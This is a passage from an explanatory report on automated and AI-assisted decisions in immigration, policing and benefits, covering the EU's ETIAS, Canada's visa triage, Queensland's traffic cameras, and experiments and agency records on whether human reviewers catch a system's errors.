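Defenders of the official position can reply that its weak points can be fixed. Norris told Parliament that all Home Office staff had to complete a learning package called "AI for all" in 2025, and that caseworkers had comprehensive training on the policy search tool before its launch. Alsherif and Deen call "AI for all" generic. They do not mention the search tool training, whose content Norris did not describe. Green accepts that training helps, but cites studies in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

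Source links would probably help more. The Home Office has said it could revisit its choice to leave them out of the summaries. With a link beside each statement, an official could check a suspicious one in seconds. But links wouldn't show what a summary had left out. Even if every line of Nodira's summary had been correctly referenced, the caseworker would still not have learned about the contract on page 31.

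Sampling can find omissions because a specialist compares the tool's output with the whole transcript. Managers can use the results to judge how often the tool fails and whether to withdraw it, but claimants outside the sample still depend on the official to catch omissions.

One measure Green lists as promising is to have people record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which improved how they used it in some experiments. A caseworker could read the transcript and note a first view of the claim before opening the AI summary, then look again if the two differed. That first note might take a minute for a face match or a risk score, but for a 50-page interview it would take most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

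## The case for letting AI decide some cases alone

Several objections to AI in these decisions are much weaker when the applicant gets the visa. The more cautious supporters of automation want machines to approve easy cases and officers to handle any case that might end in refusal. Bolder supporters would also let machines refuse people, wherever the machines decide better than officials.

### Approvals by machine, refusals by officers

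An officer who opens every application spends much of the day on obvious cases and has only the remaining time for difficult ones. If software approves the easy applications, those applicants hear sooner and the officer can spend longer on the rest. The software will sometimes approve someone it should have refused, but no applicant loses a job, a family visit or their liberty through that mistake. The harm falls on the public, and for a short visit it may be an overstay or occasionally something worse.

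#### The EU's travel permit

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) applies this idea to short visits. It will cover people from 59 countries whose citizens can enter without a visa, according to the Government of the Netherlands, and they will need its permit for 30 European countries. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), which the EU has since amended, sets out what happens to an application:

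1. The system checks that the applicant has completed the form and paid the fee, then opens a file.
2. It searches police, border, visa and asylum databases. It looks, for example, for a stolen passport, an entry ban or an earlier overstay.
3. It looks for a "yes" to any of the background questions and compares the applicant with a security watchlist and a set of *risk indicators*. These draw on facts such as nationality, home address, education and occupation.
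4. If nothing matches, the system issues the permit and no person sees the application.
5. If something does match, which the regulation calls a *hit*, staff in a central unit have 12 hours to check that the record really concerns this applicant. If it doesn't, and there is no other hit, they delete it and the system issues the permit.
6. If the hit is genuine, or doubts about identity remain, an officer in one of the participating countries issues or refuses the permit. An applicant whose only problem is a "yes" to a background question goes straight to this officer.

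Applicants should get a decision within 96 hours, unless the officer asks for more documents or, in exceptional cases, an interview. Most of the process is a database search, which does not require a trained model. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) also lists a database of non-EU citizens' criminal records among those the system will search.

The officer at the last step sometimes has little to decide. The European Parliament and Council require a refusal if the EU's police database lists the passport as lost, stolen or invalid, or contains an alert banning the applicant from entry. The officer can check that the alert concerns the right person but can't grant the permit even if they think the ban was unfair. Whoever entered the alert, perhaps years earlier, already decided the outcome. By contrast, an officer may never refuse automatically because of a risk indicator and must assess each applicant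 individually.

Other countries can also decide the case. If one of them supplied the data behind a hit, its officials have 60 hours to give an opinion. Silence counts as approval, but a single objection obliges the responsible officer to refuse. Officers must record their reasons whether they grant or refuse, so they cannot avoid the paperwork by refusing, as the caseworker in Nodira's example could. The one exception to this balance is that an officer who grants a permit against the advice of Europol, the EU's police agency, must specifically justify doing so.

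As of December 2026, ETIAS is not operating. The EU had planned to launch it in November 2023, then in 2024, 2025 and the last quarter of 2026. Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported the latest postponement in August. In October, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told member states in a letter that it would launch in 2027, according to the Serbian news report *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*, published by Kurir. The Commission has set no exact date, though Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* relays a Polish newspaper's report that the Polish government expects a start between April and June. Until ETIAS launches, there will be no figures from live use on how many applicants get a hit, how many hits are false or how often officers grant a permit after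 a genuine one.

#### Canada's visitor visas

Canada already lets software give some applicants final approval for an electronic travel authorization, which resembles the planned EU permit, according to *Uses of technology across the department* by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). The software follows rules that officers wrote. IRCC introduced a more limited kind of automation for visitor visas in 2018, starting with online applications from China and India, and extended it to all other countries in January 2022.

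An applicant for a Canadian visitor visa must be both eligible and admissible. *Eligibility* means meeting the visa's conditions, such as being likely to leave on time. *Admissibility* means that nothing else, such as a criminal record, bars the applicant from the country. IRCC's models identify routine applications and approve their eligibility automatically. An officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says routine applications include those from certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. The models sort all other applications by complexity, and officers assess both eligibility and admissibility.

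None of IRCC's systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse it, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. The visitor-visa models can, however, settle eligibility in the applicant's favour before an officer opens the file. The department rated the impact of this triage at level 2 of 4 under the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, according to IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023).

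IRCC teaches officers that the lack of an automatic approval is not in itself a reason to refuse an application, though they may still refuse it after reviewing it. It takes a stronger precaution with another tool, which uses patterns in confirmed fraud cases to pick applications for further verification. Officers who decide those applications don't see the tool's output directly. IRCC says a two-step process guards against officers refusing someone "simply because" an automated system flagged them.

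That precaution would be hard to copy for visitor visas. Officers have to know whether an applicant's eligibility is already approved so they know what is left to assess. They can therefore see when the model did not approve someone, and only training discourages them from holding that against the applicant.

#### Queensland's traffic cameras

Police and transport authorities can use the same division of labour, with a machine that clears people and officers who confirm offences. In the Australian state of Queensland, roadside cameras photograph drivers, and AI looks for a phone in use or a seatbelt that is missing or badly worn. The transport department first deployed the system, which the company Acusensus developed, in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence*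 (2025) gives these totals for 2024:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | – |
| Reviews by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Potential offences reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

One photograph can count twice because the AI may check it for both phones and seatbelts. The total for fines includes fines that the state later withdrew.

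In Queensland, about 96% of the images the AI flagged led to no fine. Detroit's police chief said his department's face-recognition system was wrong about 96% of the time. A false match in Detroit could end in an innocent person's arrest. Queensland can let its AI flag far too many images because people examine each one before anything happens to a driver, and if a reviewer rejects the image, the driver never hears about it.

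These reviewers also have an easier job than a visa caseworker. The photograph the AI assessed contains nearly all the evidence, and the question is narrow. Two people at the revenue office review each potential offence before anyone issues a fine, and the driver can still contest it in court. The vendor's staff reject about 19 of every 20 images they see, so they are unlikely to get into the habit of agreeing with the machine.

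The AI discards roughly 206 million assessments a year without individual review. Mistakes at this stage let offenders off, which matters for road safety but does not punish anyone wrongly. They could still make enforcement unequal. For instance, if the AI often missed phones in the high cabs of lorries, car drivers would receive more than their share of the fines. The transport department runs weekly audits to check that the AI's results agree with human assessments. These audits might reveal such a pattern if they include enough discarded images.

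The Queensland Audit Office also found that the department had not completed the full ethical risk assessment that state policy has required since September 2024, and had relied mainly on privacy assessments. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads (2025) replied that it had introduced the cameras before the policy existed.

### The applicants left for the officers

Automatic approval changes the mix of applications that officers see. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a visa and 50 of them should be refused. The system approves 600 people, including 5 of those 50, and sends the other 400 applications to officers.

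| | System approves | Officer decides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit approval | 595 | 355 | 950 |
| Merit refusal | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share who merit refusal | 0.8% | 11.25% | 5% |

Before automation, one in 20 of the files officers reviewed merited refusal, compared with one in nine now, so officers have a statistical reason to be more suspicious of the files they receive. But 355 of the 400 people in the queue should get a visa, and an officer who expects trouble may interpret an unexplained deposit or a vague travel plan less generously.

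That doesn't mean more people are wrongly refused. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 2% of the applicants who merit approval. They turned away 19 people by mistake when they handled all 1,000 files, and at the same error rate they turn away about seven now that they handle 400. Their error rate would have to rise above 5% before automation increased the number of mistaken refusals. This comparison overstates the benefit of automation, because officers probably made most of the 19 mistakes on difficult files, which they still handle. But if they used to spend 20 minutes on each file, the same staff could now spend 50. An agency that cuts staff instead loses this benefit, and its officers still have the more suspicious queue.

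The mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants come from country A and 500 from country B, and 25 from each should be refused. The system approves 400 applicants from A, including 3 who should be refused, but only 200 from B, including 2 who should be refused.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who merit approval | 475 | 475 |
| Of these, sent to an officer | 78 | 277 |
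| Chance of going to an officer | 16% | 58% |
| Mistaken refusals, if officers wrongly refuse 4% of those they see | 3 | 11 |

The applicants from both countries are equally deserving, and the officers treat everyone in their queue alike, yet applicants from B receive more than three times as many mistaken refusals. Because officers make every refusal, a department could truthfully say that its software never refuses an application, even with this result.

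A rule can produce such a gap without mentioning nationality. If previous approval makes a case routine, people from countries whose citizens Canada has often refused will qualify less often. Those who don't qualify go to an officer, who may refuse them again, leaving them without the approval that would have helped next time. Whether this happens in Canada depends on the other rules in the models and on how officers treat the remaining files. In ETIAS, nationality is one of the facts that can trigger a risk indicator, so its effect could be more direct.

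An agency could look for the problem by publishing each group's automatic approval rate and how often officers later approve the applicants the system didn't. A high approval rate among those applicants would suggest that the system sends too many deserving people to officers. The agency could also add a random tenth of the files the system would approve to the officers' queue, without marking them. In the first example, that would add 60 files and lower the share meriting refusal only from 11.25% to 9.9%, so officers would still have reason to be suspicious of files in the queue. But the agency could estimate how many people the system approves by mistake, which it can't learn from files that no officer reads.

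### Letting the better decider refuse as well

If software would wrongly refuse fewer people than officials do, a government that keeps the officials is choosing to accept more wrongful refusals. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Alicia Lai make this comparison in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022). The alternative to software is an official who has a limited memory, gets tired and may be prejudiced, but critics compare software with an ideal decision-maker. Officials working in groups can also go along with their colleagues or leave the hard work to them. Coglianese and Lai describe human decision-making as an algorithm too, and one that is hardly transparent. For example, an official may not know why one applicant seemed honest and another did not.

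Coglianese and Lai would let machines make only some decisions. An agency should first, they say, check that the task suits machine learning, which needs a clearly defined goal, enough data and future cases that resemble past ones. It should then show that the system would improve on the existing process. Ben Green also wants proof before use, but he would rule out some uses even if the software performed well. Coglianese and Lai instead ask whether a person or a machine would do the particular task better.

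In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago examines the opposing idea, that people have a right to have a human decide their case. He considers four possible grounds for it. A human might be more accurate, let people take part and receive reasons, treat them as individuals, or spare society wider harms. Huq finds that none of these justifies a general right, partly because human decisions often fall short on the same points. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is well calibrated if events it rates at a 20% risk happen about 20% of the time. Huq's right is broader, because it would also protect fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment.

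Under Huq's proposal, Nodira would have no right to a human caseworker, but she could challenge a system that ignored page 31 or made more mistakes about people from Uzbekistan than about others. To do so, she would need to know that a system had decided her case and get expert help to examine that system. People facing removal rarely have either, so the proposal would depend on public testing and funded lawyers at least as much as on the right itself.

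Supporters of letting AI decide alone must also say who can be questioned about a refusal. One possible answer is to hold the head of the agency responsible for every decision the system makes. The head could explain why the agency trusted the system and how it tested it, but probably not why the system rated a particular applicant as not credible. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments that people often did not owe, shows how much harm a badly designed system can do before anyone in authority stops it.

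Sir Geoffrey Vos, who became head of civil justice in England and Wales in 2021, suggested in 2026 that people may prefer faster justice from a machine. That is plausible for small debt disputes, which both sides may mainly want to end. An asylum seeker has more reason to want an official who can ask follow-up questions, but one who has already waited a year for an appeal may value speed too.

An agency could find out whether applicants prefer a machine's decision by letting them choose between one today and an official's decision later, with the right to have an official reconsider any refusal. The choices would show a preference only if the wait for an official were reasonably short. If a government let that wait grow to two years, nearly everyone might choose the machine to avoid it, and the government could report that they preferred the machine.

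### When nobody knows the right answer

To give a decision to whichever is better at it, software or officials, an agency has to measure how well each does, and for some tasks it can. Reviewers can usually agree whether a photograph shows a driver holding a phone. Staff handling an ETIAS hit can establish whether two records concern the same person. For tasks like these, an agency can give the same cases to both and count the mistakes (a later section compares their error rates).

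Decisions on visitor visas are harder to check. An agency can record whether the people it admits leave on time, and the EU's Entry/Exit System is designed to identify overstayers. But the agency never learns whether the people it refused would have left. Suppose officials refuse 50 people and a new system would have admitted 30 of them. The records can't show which decision was right for those 30, because none of them travelled. The agency could admit a random few of the people it would otherwise refuse and record whether they leave on time. That might be acceptable for ordinary tourists, but hardly for people the agency considers a security risk.

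In asylum cases the missing information is usually missing for good. A claim depends on what would happen to the person after returning, and the state rarely finds out, whether it grants protection or removes them. Researchers can compare the software's answers with three substitutes for the truth:

- Past decisions show whether the software imitates officials. If those officials were too sceptical of people who give vague dates, a system that agreed with them 95% of the time would have learned the same mistake.
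- Appeal results come from a second, often more careful, decision-maker. They cover only people who appealed, and some people with good claims have no lawyer or give up.
- A panel of experts can decide a set of claims independently. Where its members agree, their answer is a reasonable standard, but the disputed claims are the ones for which the agency most needs a test.

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy. A researcher can submit the same asylum claim twice, changing only the name or nationality in a case where that shouldn't affect the result, and see whether the decision changes. Software might well do better than officials on this test, which would be an advantage in a system that scholars have compared to roulette. But software can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it disbelieves every claimant who can't name the month in which something happened.

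Knowing the right answer in every case may not settle whether officials or an AI system decide better, because one kind of mistake can be worse than another. Suppose officials and a system each decide the same 1,000 asylum claims. Officials wrongly refuse 25 people and wrongly accept 15, while the system wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly accepts 40. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the officials are better, with 40 mistakes to the system's 50. If sending a refugee back to danger is at least twice as bad as protecting someone who didn't qualify, the system is better. Testing can provide the four numbers, but a parliament or minister has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

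Many asylum decisions don't meet Coglianese and Lai's conditions, because the goal is disputed and the data record what officials decided, not whether they were right. Like them, Huq ties the limits of machine decisions to what prediction can technically achieve. A model might give an asylum seeker a 30% chance of persecution on return, but no agency could check whether the model was well calibrated without knowing what happened to the people it sent back.

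## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

When a government promises that an officer will approve every arrest or refusal, it relies on that officer to notice when the software is wrong. How much this helps depends on three numbers. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors, but they also spoil a share *w* of the correct outputs, for example by dismissing a true match. The error rate after review is

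*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The left-hand term covers the errors that reviewers miss, and the right-hand term covers the errors they add.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. If reviewers check every case, correct 30% of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs, they will fix 30 cases and introduce 18 new errors. That leaves 88 cases wrong, 12 fewer than without review. If they corrected 70% of the errors and still wrongly changed 2% of the correct outputs, 48 cases would be wrong.

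| Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 70% | 2% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |

In the last row, good reviewers more than double the error rate of a very accurate system, because there are 99 correct outputs they could spoil for every error they could fix. Review reduces total mistakes only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the share of errors that reviewers correct must be more than nine times the share of correct outputs they spoil. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the research, confirms that people sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair.

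The formula gives equal weight to a missed suspect and a wrongful stop, which the police should not do. The value of *d* can also change for the same reviewer, depending on how much time they have, what they can see and whether they look at all. Vagle (2026) argues in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that an investigation before Angela Lipps's arrest would readily have cleared her.

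### Checking a face match

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how a machine's answer affects the person who checks it. They used an algorithm to pick 12 pairs of photographs that were hard to judge, half of which showed the same person. They then asked 376 paid volunteers from Maryland, not police officers, whether each pair showed the same person.

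One group of volunteers saw only pairs of photographs. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another human. For every pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels contained no useful information. The researchers excluded 33 volunteers who failed an easy test with celebrity faces.

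| What the volunteer saw | Said "same" when the people were different | Said "same" when the person was the same |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% because each label helped on some pairs and hurt on others. The label's supposed source, computer or human, also made no difference, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone.

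A label might distract people, so that they notice less of the difference between two faces, or it might lower the resemblance they require before calling the faces a match. Howard and colleagues separated these effects using *signal detection theory*, which measures how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart independently of where they draw the line between them. The volunteers told faces apart about equally well with and without labels, but they drew the line in a different place. The shift was a full step in the middle of the seven-point answer scale, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". Telling officers to look harder may therefore not help much, since these volunteers were already looking carefully and had no time limit.

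The results also provide values for the formula if a "same person" label is treated as a police alert. The volunteers rejected 75% of the false alerts (*d*) and 28% of the true ones (*w*). If 100 alerts came in and 10 were false, reviewers with those rates would dismiss seven or eight of the false alerts and about 25 of the true ones. The total number of mistakes would rise from 10 to about 28, but two or three innocent people would face a stop instead of 10. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight is given to wrongful stops compared with missed matches. Real officers would probably dismiss fewer alerts of both kinds, because most of their comparisons would be easier than these and they would learn that the system is usually right.

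#### Hurry and masks

Earlier experiments by Fysh and Bindemann used a fictitious algorithm that was right on 60% of face pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants followed the algorithm's labels even when told to ignore them. The paper also reports that people rely on the algorithm more when they are short of time, and the officer who stopped Callum had about twenty seconds.

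Poor images have a similar effect. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm's answer swayed people more when the faces wore masks. This is a problem for police work, where detectives often turn to the software because the picture is bad. The man St. Louis police mistook for Christopher Gatlin wore a hood and a surgical mask.

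Detectives who search a database also have to choose from a list of faces, which is harder than judging one pair. Howard and colleagues describe an experiment by White and others in which people compared a face with eight candidates that an algorithm had picked as similar. Fewer than 70% of their answers were correct.

Algorithms help people on average. In experiments using scores from a real face-matching system, people who saw the scores were more accurate than people who worked unaided. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* also reports a benefit when mismatches are rare, but finds that people are biased towards the system's answer. It describes the joint performance of people and algorithms as "far from ideal", because people are not good at telling when the system is wrong and they should correct it, and when they are wrong and should defer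 to it.

### Advice that fits what the officer already thinks

*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which working police officers in the Netherlands used a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

That suggests *d* could be fairly high when a recommendation strikes an officer as odd and close to zero when it confirms a hunch. If a system wrongly sends patrols to a street that officers already consider rough, nobody is likely to object, and software trained on past police records is prone to that kind of mistake.

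In Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They followed the prediction no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case that alertness could fade as people forget the scandal.

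#### Overseers who knew the system discriminated

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well or repaid generously.

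About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model, which used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

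The warning made no apparent difference. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, 55% of the time. Choosing between two applicants at random would match the model's advice about half the time, so these professionals hardly deferred to it, but they deferred no less when the model discriminated. A list of warnings, like the one the Wisconsin Supreme Court required for risk scores, may have as little effect.

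The fair model reduced gender bias in the choices but not nationality bias. Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode fair advice to get the applicant they favoured. In the formula, these overrides count as correct outputs changed to wrong ones. Reviewers with the authority to override a system can also do so for bad reasons.

The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the generic advice. Their pay depended on the applicant's performance, and the generic advice was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' own checks, at about 91% against 85%. In later interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the advice, and said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Caseworkers and officers with targets to meet may well do the same. The EU Policy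 Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

#### Language models

In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. The university team wrote the advice itself to control the bias. Participants' choices mirrored that bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

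This doesn't show how well people check text written by a language model. A face match or a hiring recommendation is a single answer for a reviewer to accept or reject. A half-page summary contains perhaps twenty statements, any of which could be wrong, and it can also mislead by omission. In-Mind notes that people find it harder to tell accurate from inaccurate output as AI becomes more advanced, partly because generated text is often persuasive. *d* could therefore be lower for police reports and asylum summaries than for face matches, but that is a guess, and the Home Office's pilots did not measure it.

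### A judge with and without a score

Most of these experiments used invented decisions, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in real criminal cases. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and whether to require cash bail. In a random selection of cases, the judge received a score estimating the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. In the others, the judge decided without it. Because the selection was random, any consistent difference between the two groups must come from the score.

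Receiving the score did not noticeably improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. This is strong evidence on whether advice helps, but weaker evidence on whether a judge catches bad advice. Average accuracy would look the same whether the judge ignored the score or the score corrected some decisions and spoiled about as many others.

The Dane County judge and the Dutch police officers and civil servants are the only working officials in these experiments. None of the experiments included immigration caseworkers.

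### What agencies' own records show

#### Spain's risk scores for victims of partner violence

Spanish police have used the VioGén software since 2007 to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. They reportedly kept about 95% of its scores. Officers could raise a score but not lower it, so in the other 5% of cases an officer thought the woman was in more danger than the software had estimated. Any scores that officers thought were too high are counted in the 95%, so the records can't be used to tell how often that happened.

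The 95% agreement rate also doesn't show whether the scores were right. An officer interviewing a frightened woman can ask about things the questionnaire leaves out. Officers who did so, found nothing and kept the score would count as agreeing with the system, but so would officers who just filled in the form and moved on.

In 2025, Spain replaced the system with VioGén 2, which dropped the lowest category, "no appreciable risk." Every woman the software assesses now counts as being at some risk, so officers no longer have to catch cases where it wrongly places a woman in that category. The 95% figure comes from the old system and doesn't measure how officers treat the new scores.

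#### ICE's detention tool

After an immigration arrest, ICE's Risk Classification Assessment scores the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, and recommends whether to detain them. In 2017, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, so it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes this as part of a series of changes that brought the recommendations closer to a policy of detention.

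An ICE officer who wants to detain someone no longer has to override a recommendation to release. ICE could therefore report fewer overrides after 2017 even if neither its officers nor its software became more accurate. A change in an override rate is hard to interpret unless the agency also publishes its changes to the tool.

#### The Home Office's IPIC

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) applies written rules to immigration records and recommends which person a caseworker should deal with next, and for what action. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained user guides and other documents after a year of freedom-of-information requests. The documents show that a caseworker must give an explanation to reject a recommendation but not to accept one, and has longer to change a rejection than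 an acceptance.

Green had warned about rules that require paperwork only for accepting or only for rejecting a recommendation. The time limits also favour acceptance. A caseworker has longer to correct a wrong rejection than a wrong acceptance, although a wrong acceptance is more likely to harm the migrant. Privacy International asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations.

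In its reply, recorded in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them and encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action isn't appropriate. An accepted recommendation has no effect until a member of staff enters the action in the main casework system. That extra step could give staff time to reconsider, but it may not lead them to do so. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, which can reveal a bad rule but can't identify a caseworker who accepts every recommendation.

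Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what IPIC covers. Privacy International says the training materials refer to bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office says IPIC never recommends whether to grant an application or bail, only which case to move forward. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it ruled only on whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, not on whether the tool complied with data protection law. A recommendation to consider someone's removal next still affects that person, even if it leaves the result open.

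Wrong records are harder for a caseworker to spot than wrong rules. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which the Home Office listed people under incorrect names, photographs or immigration statuses. If IPIC recommends action against a woman because the database wrongly shows her visa as expired, a caseworker who checks the database will see the same error. Review catches these errors only if the reviewer has a source of information that the software did not use, such as a letter from the woman or a call to her lawyer.

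In August 2025 the group filed a complaint with the ICO. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes the complaint, which also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The Home Office uses this tool every quarter to review people who wear GPS ankle tags as a condition of immigration bail. The tool calculates a "harm score" that sets the minimum time a person stays on the tag, then recommends either keeping the tag or switching to a device that the person carries and that requires biometric checks several times a day.

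The Home Office used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating but did not report a decision. The complaint claims that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations. This claim is based on how the tools work, and the Home Office would have to release figures on what caseworkers do before anyone could tell how large the effect is.

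### Three offices with the same override rate

An acceptance rate for IPIC would not by itself show whether reviewers catch its errors, because reviewers can override correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and *w* the share of correct ones they override, the override rate is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*w*. Offices with very different values of *e*, *d* and *w* can have the same override rate. In this invented example, each office overrides 50 of 1,000 recommendations.

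| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers correct | 45 | 40 | 10 |
| Correct ones that reviewers spoil | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong after review | 10 | 170 | 230 |

Office A has a good system and attentive reviewers. Office B has a poor system, and its reviewers let most of the errors through. Office C's reviewers choose which recommendations to override no better than chance, and their final decisions contain more mistakes than the system made. All three could report that staff accept 95% of recommendations, which a minister could cite as proof of accuracy and a campaigner as proof of rubber-stamping.

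A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Officers might be catching the mistakes of bad software, or they might be overriding fair software to suit their own preferences, as some of the Italian and German professionals did.

Override rates can help an inspector decide which files to open. A caseworker who has accepted 3,000 recommendations in a row probably isn't reading them, unless the recommendations are very simple. If officers override twice as often for applicants from one country as for another, someone should find out why. A sudden fall in overrides after managers raise the daily quota suggests officers have stopped checking. But to tell whether officers are catching errors, the inspector still has to know which recommendations were wrong.

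### Planting errors

An agency can measure *d* directly by mixing unmarked, known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Airports do this with baggage scanners, which occasionally show staff images of weapons that aren't in the bag. An immigration office could take closed cases, alter some of the recommendations and mix the cases in with live files. Someone would have to intercept each planted case before the decision took effect. Police can't plant false alerts about real passers-by, but they could plant them about volunteers or use recorded footage to test officers.

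Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they catch 60 out of 200, their true catch rate is probably between about 24% and 37%. If they catch 6 out of 20, it could be from about 15% to 52%, which is too wide a range to tell a weak check from a fairly good one. A large agency could spread 200 planted cases over a year without adding much work, but a small police force would need to pool its results with others.

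The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Reviewers will catch a summary that gives the claimant the wrong name, so a test full of such mistakes would overstate how well they catch real errors. Specialists who check the Home Office's asylum summaries already have real failures to draw on. Their checks give a rough value for *e*, but the department still lacks a value for *d*. It should also plant correct cases with known answers to measure *w*, since reviewers who know about the test may start rejecting anything that looks slightly strange.

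Planting errors works only where someone knows the right answer, so it can't test judgements of credibility in asylum cases.

### A second officer who has not seen the output

Blind second review can help with those cases. An agency picks files at random and gives them to another officer, who decides from the original material without seeing the system's output or the first officer's decision. Suppose officers' decisions differ from the system's recommendation in 5% of cases when they see it and in 15% when they don't. Seeing the recommendation then seems to have changed the outcome in about 10% of cases, and the agency can learn this without knowing which outcomes were right. Howard and colleagues similarly detected the effect of their labels by comparing volunteers who saw different labels with each other and with a group that saw none.

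That gap doesn't prove the influence was harmful, because the recommendation may have saved the first officer from a mistake. To check, a senior officer or outside panel could examine the disputed files without knowing who reached which result. The agency should also have two unaided officers decide some of the same files. If they disagree with each other in 14% of cases, most of the disagreement with the software may be ordinary variation between officers.

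Howard and colleagues mention a way to build this independence into live cases instead of only testing for it. An examiner judges the faces without seeing the algorithm's answer, and another person combines the two results. This takes more staff time than asking an officer to confirm an alert. An officer following someone down a street can't wait for it, but a detective with days to prepare a warrant application has time.

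## Do the systems make fewer errors than officials?

Coglianese and Lai would give a decision to software if it makes fewer mistakes than officials do. To apply that test, an agency needs both error rates, but the officials' rate is often harder to find. Instead, researchers usually measure how much officials disagree with one another and how often their decisions are later overturned.

### Judges in the same court

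US immigration courts use automated procedures to assign asylum cases to judges at random, according to *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality* by TRAC, a nonprofit that analyses immigration court data. Judges in the same court should therefore see about the same mix of cases and grant asylum at about the same rate.

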